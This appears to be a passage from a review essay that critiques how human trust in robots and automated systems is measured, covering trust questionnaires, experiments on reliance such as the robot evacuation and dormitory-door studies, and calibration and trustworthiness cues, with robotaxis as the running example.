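Moritz Körber's 2019 scale starts from a definition of trust, which the Jian scale lacks. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, Körber defines trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, whether or not the user can monitor it or intervene. This is very close to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust between people, and it suits a robotaxi passenger, who can do little to monitor the car or intervene.

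The scale has 19 items and covers more topics than the Jian scale. Six items are about whether the system is capable and reliable, and four are about whether the person can understand and predict it. Two are about the developers, including whether they take the user's well-being seriously. Another two are about experience with similar systems, three are about automated systems in general, and only two are about trusting or relying on this particular system. The items about developers are especially useful for robotaxis, because a passenger can rate the company separately from the car. But no item directly measures willingness to be vulnerable, which was the definition of trust.

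Kristin Schaefer designed a third scale, specifically for robots, in a 2013 doctoral thesis. It has 40 items, and people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do certain things, such as function successfully or malfunction. Razin and Feigh mention it as an example of the field's most concrete progress. Researchers can compare some of these percentages with the robot's record, which they can't do with ratings from 1 to 7. If people expect a delivery robot to malfunction 2% of the time and it malfunctions 10% of the time, their expectations are too high. However, much of the scale measures only what people predict, and philosophers such as Nickel have good reasons for thinking that trust is more than prediction.

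The HRI Scale Database, run at George Mason University, rates trust questionnaires against 13 checks. The Jian scale passes six and Körber's passes eight. The Jian scale fails partly because the original paper did not define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. Körber's paper defined trust and reported tests of both, but the reviewers judged that the items do not capture the definition and that too few people took part for the number of items. Körber also added two items after finishing the analysis.

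These percentages weight every check equally, so describing how the items were written counts as much as testing whether they are valid. The percentages therefore don't measure accuracy. The ratings are also based on the papers that introduced the scales, so the tests by Scharowski and colleagues don't make up for what the Jian scale's designers left out, though they show a good deal about how the scale performs now.

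### Attitudes towards robots

Researchers studying trust in robots often use two other questionnaires, although neither was designed to measure trust. The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) has three parts, covering interaction with robots, their social influence, and emotions in dealing with them. The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS) measures how comfortable or uneasy people feel around robots, and what they hope and fear robots will do to society.

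These attitudes can affect trust, but they are not the same thing. Trust is directed at something a person depends on, and someone can dislike the idea of robots without depending on any. Even when people do depend on a robot, their feelings about robots may not match their trust in that one. For example, a nervous passenger may be sure that a robotaxi will get her home. Someone who likes robots may also refuse to let a particular model near a baby.

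*Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) treats both questionnaires as measures of trust. In the study, 37 people in Britain and 37 in Japan remotely controlled robotic arms to stack cubes into towers, for ten minutes at a time, and then answered five NARS items. Answers from Japan were significantly less negative overall (p < 0.05), and the researchers concluded that the Japanese participants seemed to trust robots more.

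The items do not support that conclusion very well. One was about feeling nervous operating a robot in front of other people, which may be stage fright. Another was the statement that the word "robot" means nothing to the respondent. The only item that showed a significant difference by itself was about hating the idea of robots or AI making judgements, which is closer to an opinion about how society should use them.

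The comparison has other problems too. The Japanese participants built an average of 10.5 towers with one robot arm. The British participants averaged 3.25 and 1.03 towers with two different arms, so they had just had a much more frustrating time with robots. The Japanese participants were also paid and recruited through an agency, whereas the British ones were unpaid. Even a perfectly matched comparison would need evidence that the items work the same way in both countries.

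### Which parts of the chain the scales capture

Sorting the items of the Jian and Körber scales by their place in the chain from trustworthiness to behaviour gives roughly the following result.

| What the items are about | Jian scale | Körber scale |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity and general propensity to trust | 1 item | 5 items |
| Perceived trustworthiness of the system or its developers | 7 items | 12 items |
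| Trust in the system | 4 items | 2 items |
| Actual behaviour | None | None |

Some items could go in more than one row. For example, being confident in a car's capabilities is hard to separate from judging it capable. But on any reasonable count, most items in both scales are about perceived trustworthiness, as are most items in Schaefer's scale and in Malle and Ullman's measure. None of these scales measures actual trustworthiness, so a high score could reflect either good judgement or overtrust. Researchers need other methods to find out what people do.

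The items also suit passengers better than bystanders. Pedestrians may not know whether a robotaxi "provides security". They can more easily say whether they are wary of it or expect it to hurt them, so the distrust items may work better for them than the trust items.

Scales mix the links of the chain partly because researchers disagree about what trust is. Razin and Feigh list work that treats it as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, confidence or reliance. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe it as road users' subjective evaluation of a vehicle's ability to drive safely, which Everett and colleagues would call perceived trustworthiness. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* adds that the main models of trust seldom specify how to measure their parts, so researchers often invent measures that treat trust as a single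 thing.

Razin and Feigh are more optimistic. In their meta-analysis, they left the definition of trust open and looked for what validated questionnaires have in common. They matched similar factors that researchers had given different names, and combined the regression models from experiments that used multi-factor questionnaires. They conclude that a consensus is emerging on the structure of trust in technology. They may be right, but questionnaires can also be similar because their designers borrow from each other. Jian and colleagues, for example, took some of their original words from earlier questionnaires and kept them even when the students thought they had nothing to do with trust.

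Factor analysis also makes researchers more likely to mix items about trust with items about its causes or effects, because it groups items whose answers rise and fall together. People who think a car is reliable usually trust it as well, and the correlation is the same whether believing that the car is reliable is part of trusting it, a reason for trusting it or a result of trusting it. Razin and Feigh distinguish between a "reflective" construct, which underlies people's answers to the items, and a "formative" one, which the items together define. "I can trust the system" fits the reflective description well, but "The system is reliable" may instead describe a reason for trust. Researchers cannot tell which it is from a high alpha.

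This matters most when researchers study how trust changes. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control for the first time, on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But one of the 12 items is "I am familiar with the system", and ten drives would make anyone more familiar with it. If a driver's answer to that item rose from 1 to 7 and her other answers stayed the same, her average would rise by half a point, even if she trusted the system no more than before.

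## What experiments on reliance show

None of the main trust scales records what people do, so many researchers instead give people a choice that involves a machine and treat the choice as a sign of trust. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, see an advantage in this, because asking people about their trust makes them reflect on it and may change their answer. The disadvantage is that people also rely on machines for many reasons other than trust.

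### Four ways to infer trust from behaviour

Some experiments measure trust by whether people take a machine's advice. Gaudiello and colleagues tested 56 French speakers with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a four-year-old. Participants judged which of two objects was heavier, which of two sounds was higher, or which colour dominated a picture. The robot contradicted them unless the answer was obvious, and the experimenter asked whether they wanted to change their answer. The study counted each change as trust. People changed their answers more often on these perceptual questions than on social ones, such as which of two items was more suitable for a swimming pool.

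This suggests that participants had more confidence in the robot's sensors than in its common sense. But most of the pairs were nearly identical, so many participants were probably guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching, and may switch out of self-doubt without thinking the robot is any good at weighing things.

The same problem arises when the advice is a number. Researchers then often calculate how far a person moves towards it:

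$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a passenger expects a journey to take 20 minutes, the car's screen shows 30, and she settles on 25, she has given the car's estimate a weight of 0.5. That weight may overstate her trust in the car. Averaging two independent guesses is sensible even when neither is better than the other, so she may think the car is no better than she is at estimating journey times.

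Researchers also look at whether people hand over a task, but this is an imperfect sign of trust because people may have no good alternative. A man with a broken wrist might let a home robot carry hot soup because he cannot carry it himself, and watch it anxiously all the way to the table.

Researchers can measure how often a person supervising a machine checks it, or how quickly she takes over. Few interventions may mean she trusts the machine, but they may also mean she has not noticed a problem, does not know what to do about it, or assumes the experimenter will step in before anything goes wrong.

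The last method comes from economics. In a typical trust game, a player starts with $10 and sends some amount $x$ to a partner. The experimenter triples it, and the partner returns a fraction $r$ of what it received. The player ends up with

$$10 - x + 3rx$$

so sending money pays only if the partner returns more than a third. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) used an economic game with a remotely operated robot called Nexi. People trusted it less if it had touched its face and hands, crossed its arms and leaned back while they were talking. Money gives the player something real to lose, which many robot experiments lack. Still, a player may send $8 because she enjoys a gamble or because keeping it all feels rude. Researchers can check for the first of these by offering the same odds with a lottery in place of the partner. It is also unclear what a robot would want with the money, so some players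 may really be thinking about whoever programmed it.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) showed why people who trust automation equally can use it differently. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. Their choice depended on the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use the automation when their trust was higher and to take over when their self-confidence was higher.

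Suppose two people rate their trust in an automated parking system at 7 out of 10. One, a delivery driver, rates her own parking at 9, and the other, a learner, rates his at 3. He will probably use the system and she probably won't. An experimenter who recorded only their choices would wrongly conclude that he trusts the system more.

A robotaxi passenger cannot take the wheel, so her confidence in her own driving matters less than how the car compares with a bus, a human taxi driver or staying at home.

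### Following a robot out of a fire

The best-known experiment on reliance on robots is reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to read a magazine article and fill in a survey. The main experiment had 26 participants. According to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 saw the robot take an efficient route and 13 saw it take a roundabout one. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the robot going into the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one.

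The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the doorway they had used to come in, which had exit signs.

The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost. They suggested the robot might have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. In a small follow-up, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, and according to Computerworld all five followed it anyway. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most of the six participants still did not leave the way they had come in, and two headed for the dark room.

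This behaviour is striking, but it is weak evidence about trust. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, we cannot tell from the experiment whether its earlier mistakes lowered their trust. Those who saw it get lost may have trusted it much less than the others did but still thought it a better guide than nothing. The sample was also small. Even if a fifth of all people would ignore a robot that had got lost, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 13 participants would do so.

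Following the robot may also have been reasonable. Gizmodo points out that participants might have thought it was programmed to find the best exit, perhaps because the fire was near the door they had come in by. A robot that is bad at finding conference rooms could still have a working connection to the smoke detectors. This defence does not apply to the two people who went towards the dark room.

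The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' explanations other than trust. Participants may have known that they were not in danger, been polite to the robot, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low ratings for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. Those who didn't notice the sign were not choosing the robot over it. Participants did say that they trusted the robot, but they had just followed it through smoke and had an obvious reason to justify doing so.

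People were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in virtual versions. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in which people navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people in simulations like these did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Danger may make people trust robots more, or a robot may be easier to ignore on a screen than when it is gesturing in a corridor. Researchers could help to separate these explanations by replacing the robot with a cardboard arrow pointing the same way. If everyone followed the arrow too, the result would have little to do with trust in robots.

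### Letting a robot into a dormitory

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) studied people who did not know they were in an experiment until afterwards, which avoided the problem of participants behaving well for an experimenter. In March 2016, a small wheeled robot waited by the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and asked passersby to let it in or out. The doors had signs against letting strangers follow residents in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves doing this. The study had 108 participants in 72 trials, some alone and some in groups.

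| What the robot did | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter, carrying cookies for a fictional delivery company | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made the clearest difference. Most people who were alone when they met the plain robot left it outside, and many said they could not tell what it was for. With the cookies and a company name, it got in about three-quarters of the time. People may trust a machine when they think they know its purpose, but ordinary helpfulness explains the result equally well, since it is easier to help with an errand you understand.

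Booth and colleagues count every case in which the robot got in as "overtrust", which assumes what the experiment needed to show. Their anecdotes suggest that people had various motives. One woman let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat, and a member of one group kicked it. Groups may have helped more often because each person felt less responsible, or because it was more fun with friends. People also hold doors for humans. The researchers cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

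In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it. These people probably did not think there was a serious chance of an explosion, and some may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about their concerns. Any who did think of it at the door were relying on the robot despite a worry about it, which is not what most people mean by trust.

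The researchers also asked people to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5. Those with higher ratings were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38). This is some evidence that trust was involved, though the ratings account for only about 15% of the variation in who helped. People gave their ratings after the encounter, so some of those who had opened the door may have raised their rating to match what they had done. In 18 of the 72 trials, people declined the interview.

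Comparing entering with leaving could have shown whether people were weighing the risk. Letting a robot out poses little threat to security, so people who were weighing the risk should have been more willing to do it. People who were alone let the robot out about twice as often as they let it in, but with 10 people in one group and 16 in the other, the difference was not statistically significant. Booth and colleagues conclude that people were equally likely to do either, but the samples are too small to support that conclusion because the results are also consistent with a large difference.

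### Odd requests at home

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's mistakes make people less willing to do what it asks. Forty people each met a home robot that either worked properly or made errors. The robot then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away someone's private letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not substantially less likely to do what it asked. What they were asked to do mattered more, and Booth and colleagues note that people were less willing to do things they could not undo.

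The first result suggests that people were complying with the robot's requests rather than acting on trust, since those who trusted it less would otherwise have obeyed less. They may have assumed that the researchers had planned the requests and would not let them do any real damage. The second result shows that they were not obeying blindly. But someone who is only being polite might also hesitate over irreversible requests, so this caution doesn't prove that people followed the other requests because they trusted the robot.

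In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues used similar requests to study whether people trust a robot more if they think it is autonomous. Participants imagined that they were checking on a friend's house, where Pepper, a humanoid robot, would help them feed the cat. A person controlled Pepper for both groups, but the experimenters told 16 participants that it was acting independently. They told the other 17 that a person was controlling it and showed them the control room.

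| What participants did | Told it was autonomous (16) | Told a person controlled it (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the robot their ID | 13 | 12 |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 13 | 11 |
| Played Sudoku with it | 14 | 15 |
| Asked it for help with the Sudoku | 10 | 13 |
| Danced with it | 7 | 8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The task of filling the cat's bowl was meant to test judgement, because the robot recommended one of two bottles and that bottle was labelled "diluted cleaning solution". Using it would be alarming in a real kitchen, but it is unlikely that anyone in the experiment expected a cat to drink it.

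Only one of the four trust ratings differed with the story about autonomy. People who thought the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere, at 6.36 on average compared with 5.16 (p = 0.038). With four ratings, there is a fair chance that at least one would differ this much by luck. If the difference is real, it fits poorly with the view that trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it, since the group that had just seen a person at the controls found the robot less sincere. They may have thought that a robot controlled by a person cannot be sincere, or that the operator was hiding behind it.

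Fallahi and colleagues found that telling their 33 participants about a robot's autonomy made no detectable difference to what they would do when it asked. They acknowledge that people may have complied because they saw it as part of their role in a short experiment, so the study doesn't rule out that autonomy affects trust.

Hidden operators are common in this research, and the robots at Georgia Tech, at Harvard and in Gaudiello's laboratory had them too. Such experiments can show how people treat a robot they believe is making its own decisions. They show less about how people respond to the mistakes autonomous robots really make, because a person chose each mistake and its timing.

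### Errors, habits and attention

The size of a robot's errors seems to affect how much people trust it. In *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust of Robots in an Emergency Scenario*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017) showed people an interactive storyboard in which a home robot carried out ten tasks, either correctly or with small or large errors. People then imagined an emergency and chose how far to depend on the robot. They trusted it less when its errors had been more serious. This may be compatible with everyone following the robot at Georgia Tech, because its mistake had only lost those participants a minute or two. They also had to act in a corridor full of smoke, whereas Rossi's participants only imagined an emergency.

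The timing of errors also matters. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies on this. In one, early errors led to a lasting loss of trust. In the other, trust fell further when a robot became unreliable after performing well than when it had been consistently poor.

People can also stop checking on a system that has worked well for a long time. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day they chose between a day trip with no phone and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help. The robot worked until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had spent those days on day trips.

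Trust rose quickly as the robot kept succeeding, and people checked less and less. Seeing a demonstration of the robot's skills or reading about other owners' experiences had little or no lasting effect. Ullrich and colleagues treat the decision not to check as a proxy for trust, but accept that habit and other things also affect that decision.

Whether this was overtrust is debatable. Suppose a participant puts the chance of failure on a given day at $p$, values the day trip at $R$ and would lose $L$ if the cat went unfed. It makes sense to check only if

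$$pL > R$$

By one standard rule of thumb, the chance of failure on the next day after 21 successes and no failures is 1 in 23, or about 4%. At those odds, a participant who loves her cat should still check, but one who cares more about lions might reasonably skip it. Since neither the cat nor the lions existed, some people may have stopped checking because the drive was boring, which would be evidence about $R$ and $L$ but very little about $p$.

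A robot's attention can make up for its poor performance. Manor and colleagues gave 80 students a robotic dog as a partner in an outdoor search for cubes with symbols on them. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes. It also either ignored the student or followed them around, dancing when they found a useful cube and hanging its head when they didn't. Afterwards, the students solved nine visual puzzles and saw the dog's answer to each before giving their own. The dog was wrong on five.

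Students who had worked with an incompetent dog copied its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive. Those with an attentive but incompetent dog copied it about as often as students whose dog had been competent. Questionnaire ratings of the dog's reliability and ability followed the same pattern, and the interaction between competence and attention was clearer in the ratings (p < 0.001) than in the copying (p = 0.035). One student said she could count on the attentive but incompetent dog because "It sensed me", which she took as a sign of how sophisticated it was.

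Behaviour matched ratings in this experiment, so it is better evidence of trust than most of the others. But the students weren't paid for correct answers and received no feedback on the puzzles. A student who wasn't sure of the solution might have gone along with the dog because it had been good company. That explanation would be much less plausible if the students had been paid $20 for each correct answer and the attentive dog had still been as persuasive.

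### Repairing trust

Robots can also be programmed to try to regain trust after they fail. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted bricks in storage in the other. In each task, it first succeeded and displayed a happy face, then failed, and finally displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event.

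| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The apology may have caused the recovery, but every student received one, so there is no way to tell whether ratings would have recovered without it. They might have risen anyway as the failure became less vivid. Asking people to rate a robot again right after it apologises also gives them a strong hint about what the researchers expect.

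The questionnaire makes this harder to interpret because it includes items on whether the robot is friendly and communicates well, and an apology is itself friendly communication. When the robot fetched bricks, these ratings recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. The students seem to have concluded, perhaps correctly, that the robot was nicer than they had thought but still not very good at fetching bricks.

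In earlier experiments with virtual evacuations, the timing of the robot's apology or promise mattered. In one comparison that Wagner presents, about 23% of people followed the robot when it gave its message soon after its mistake, and about 70% did when it gave the message as they were choosing an exit. If the early message restored trust, it is unclear why the effect faded so quickly. People may have forgotten the message by the time of the emergency, or a robot may be harder to ignore when it apologizes while pointing at a door.

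### When attitudes and behaviour come apart

People often rely on things they don't trust. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) gives the example of online privacy policies. Users know that a company may sell their data and don't trust it to behave well, but they click "agree" because they want the service. Conversely, in the studies that Everett and colleagues describe, people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it.

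Lee and Moray's result explains part of this second gap, because a person can trust a machine but trust herself more. Another part may arise because Booth and colleagues asked about autonomous systems in general, then compared the answers with what people did about one robot at one door. A student could think highly of autopilots and still see no reason to let an unidentified robot into her building.

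Another part of the explanation is that trust comes in degrees, while many choices are yes or no. Someone might follow a guide robot as long as she thinks it is more likely than not to be right. If its mistakes lower her estimate of that chance from 95% to 70%, her rating on a questionnaire should fall, but she will still follow it. This could explain why Salem's faulty robot got worse ratings but about the same compliance, even if no one was being polite.

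In the 2026 preprint on moral advice that Everett and colleagues discuss, people reported less trust in AI advisers than in human ones but followed their advice about as much. This result is harder to interpret, because advice can persuade people by its content, so following it may not show how much they really trusted AI. If a stranger on a train points out that your plan would hurt your sister, you may change your mind without trusting him. People can check a moral argument for themselves more easily than they can check a robotaxi's braking.

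The ratings may also have been wrong, perhaps because people are embarrassed to say they would take moral guidance from a machine. Researchers could test this by having the advisers give a verdict without reasons, so that people had only the source to go on. If people still followed AI as readily as they followed a human, it would be much harder to believe that they trusted it less.

### Eyes, skin and brains

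Bodily measures might seem to avoid the effects of participants' politeness and embarrassment. Researchers record where people look, their heart rate, how much they sweat, and the electrical activity of their brains. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats such measures as a possible way to capture the attitude of trust itself. They also let researchers collect data without interrupting a ride to ask questions.

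Gaze, sweating and heart rate are hard to interpret, however, as Naderi and colleagues note. A passenger who keeps looking at the road may be worried about the driving or enjoying the view. Sweating shows that she is physiologically aroused, but she could be afraid or thrilled by her first robotaxi ride. These measures are most useful alongside others. If a passenger's heart races each time the car approaches a junction, and she says afterwards that junctions frightened her, the two together are fairly convincing evidence of fear.

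### What an experiment needs to be about trust

Both main definitions of trust require uncertainty and something at stake. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) applies this requirement to experimental design, arguing that participants must be vulnerable and that researchers should not treat reliance or compliance as trust.

Wagner illustrates the structure with someone falling backwards into a partner's arms. Falling is worth 12 if the partner catches you and 0 if not, while standing still is worth 6 whatever the partner does. If only these payoffs matter, you should fall when you think the chance of being caught is above one half. We would learn little about your trust from your fall if the floor were covered in mattresses, because being dropped wouldn't hurt, and nothing if somebody pushed you, because you wouldn't have chosen to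 fall.

The robot experiments meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Experiment | What participants could lose | What else they could do |
|---|---|---|
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* | Their safety, if they believed in the fire | Leave by the door they came in through, if they noticed the signs |
| Booth and colleagues | Their own and their neighbours' security | Walk past the robot |
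| Salem and colleagues | Little of their own | Refuse, and perhaps feel that they were spoiling the experiment |
| Ullrich and colleagues | An imaginary cat | Make an imaginary drive |
| Fallahi and colleagues | Some privacy, when showing their ID | Refuse, as several did |
| Manor and colleagues | Nothing much | Give their own answer |

Booth's experiment does best at making participants vulnerable and giving them a free choice, but it is still unclear how many of them trusted the robot. A good experiment therefore needs both of these conditions and a way to distinguish trust from other reasons for relying on a robot. Researchers could, for example, vary the stakes while keeping the request the same. People who rely on a robot because they trust it should become more careful as the possible loss grows, while people who are just following instructions have less reason to.

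Researchers cannot expose participants to a real fire, but they can put money, time or privacy at risk instead, and Glenda Hannibal has argued that they should look more closely at everyday vulnerability. In *"The robot may not notice my discomfort"*, Hannibal, Weiss and Charisi (2021) used an interactive online survey about shopping for clothes with a robot's help, and found that they could measure how vulnerable people felt even in this ordinary setting. A shopper might be embarrassed if the robot announced her size to the whole shop, though she risks no injury. She can also do without the robot's help, whereas a pedestrian has no say in whether a robotaxi turns into his street.

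## When trust in a machine is deserved

Robinette and colleagues described people who followed a faulty robot through smoke as overtrusting it. To judge whether that is right, we need to know both how good the robot was and what people thought of it. Lee and See used the term "calibration" for the match between the two. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) quotes their definition, "how well trust matches the true capabilities of the automation". Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and undertrust falls short of them.

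Whether trust is deserved also depends on the stakes. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, discusses a definition in which people overtrust a robot when they underestimate the chance that it will fail, the loss if it does, or both. A man may know that his home robot drops one dish in a hundred and still overtrust it because he does not realise that the dish it is carrying is worth £2,000.

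Calibrated trust is an attitude, whereas appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following a machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) warn that people confuse the two. The confusion goes back at least to 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as the relation between users' reliance and a system's reliability, while Lee and Moray defined it as how well trust corresponds to capability. Bauhs and Cooke's results show why the difference matters, since information about an advice-giving program helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

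### Equal reliance, unequal results

Suppose a home robot tells its owner whether each of 100 pieces of clothing is safe to tumble dry, and it is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. For each piece, the owner either follows the robot's verdict or does the opposite. Over-reliance is the share of wrong verdicts that the owner follows, and under-reliance is the share of right verdicts that the owner rejects.

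| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 75 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Total followed | 90 | 90 |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 6.25% | 0% |
| Clothes dried correctly | 80 | 90 |

Ruth and Daniel each rely on the robot 90 times, so a researcher who counted only that would see no difference between them. But Ruth dries 80 pieces correctly, the same number she would have got by following the robot every time. Daniel dries 90 correctly, because the robot is wrong all ten times he overrules it.

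Daniel does better because he can sometimes tell when the robot is wrong, perhaps because he has noticed that it misjudges wool. Asking both people how much they trust the robot would not reveal this difference, because each would give a single score for the robot as a whole. Both might answer 6 out of 7, and both might even know that it is right four times in five, in which case their trust would be perfectly calibrated.

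High over-reliance does not always mean overtrust, either. A third owner may know that the robot is right four times in five, but not which verdicts are wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, her best policy is to follow it every time. She then follows every wrong verdict, so her over-reliance is 100%, although her trust is perfectly calibrated and her behaviour is sensible. If she instead followed a random 80% of its verdicts to match its accuracy, she could expect to dry only 68 pieces in 100 correctly, rather than 80 ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$).

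Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between trust and reliance in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge from records whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI system predicted the outcome for each student and was wrong about four. People's trust ratings correlated at only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the system, accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the system no less. People were right 73% of the time, the same as the system alone, which puts the average participant in Ruth's position.

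About half of the participants had to make their own decision before seeing the prediction. Designers have proposed this to reduce over-reliance, and one earlier experiment found that it did, but here it made over-reliance worse. The measure is rough because it depends on four students and counts anyone who agreed with a wrong prediction, including people who would have made the same mistake alone. The participants also had nothing real at stake.

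A robotaxi passenger can only accept or reject the car as a whole, so whether she relies on it too much depends on her alternatives. A robotaxi that is more dangerous than the bus may still be much safer than a lift from a friend who has been drinking. A pedestrian at a crossing faces a separate decision with each approaching car, which will either stop for him or not. Waiting for a car that would have stopped is under-reliance and loses him a few seconds. Stepping in front of one that would not stop is over-reliance and may kill him, so he should accept a great deal of under-reliance to avoid a little over-reliance.

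### How someone could judge a machine they cannot inspect

Ruth and Daniel can learn from shrunken jumpers, but a robotaxi passenger gets much less feedback about safety. At the rate Hubbard reported for California, 6.0 collisions per million miles, and with an average ride of 4.25 miles, she could expect a collision about once in 39,000 rides. If she rode to work and back every day, that would take more than fifty years. Her chance of 100 rides without a collision would be about 99.7%, compared with about 97.5% in a car ten times as dangerous, so she could learn almost nothing from 100 such rides about which car she was using.

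She has to go by something else. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe how people get from a system's actual trustworthiness to their perception of it. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model borrows from research on how people judge each other's personalities. We cannot observe directly that someone is extraverted, so we infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes, and we may be wrong. According to the model, people judge machines from cues in much the same way, and four conditions affect how accurate they are:

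- **Relevance:** the cue has to be related to how trustworthy the system is. A robotaxi's collision record is relevant, but its spotless seats are not.
- **Availability:** people need access to the cue. The company's internal test results may be highly relevant, but passengers cannot read them.
- **Detection:** people have to notice it. A safety report does not help someone who never opens the link.
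- **Utilisation:** people have to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale testing.

The model is a theory of where judgements can go wrong and does not measure how often they do. It also defines a system's actual trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. A diagnostic system that is 85% accurate may be trustworthy for a novice but not for an expert who does better without it. This makes sense for advice, but Schlicker and colleagues accept that a person who lowers her standards increases the system's actual trustworthiness. A robotaxi could then become more trustworthy, at least for one passenger, because she stopped caring about pedestrians. That would be a poor basis for allowing it on the road, so machines in public places need some standards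 that do not depend on who uses them.

Most of what a passenger knows about a robotaxi is second-hand. Schlicker and colleagues call such information secondary cues and describe how they spread. Engineers test a system and report the results to a certifier, who issues a label. The label influences a buyer, who recommends the system to someone else. Each may apply different standards or leave something out. A passenger might think a permit, a newspaper article and a friend's recommendation give her three independent reasons to trust the car, when all three depend on the same company data.

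The data may also be wrong. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note that AI developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' ability to check is limited, often on grounds of trade secrecy, privacy or security. Even an accurate safety record can go out of date. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) treats trustworthiness as relative to a time, which suits a car whose software changes.

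A second-hand cue is probably stronger evidence if its source can discover problems and has something to lose by ignoring them. California's permission for Waymo to use freeways was some evidence that the cars were fit for them, partly because the state could withdraw that permission, and did. A badge that no product has ever been denied would be much weaker evidence.

Research on whether such badges affect trust has had mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, but increased it among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviews in the same study suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more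 readily than worries about performance, so they may be less helpful for robotaxis, where performance is a major concern.

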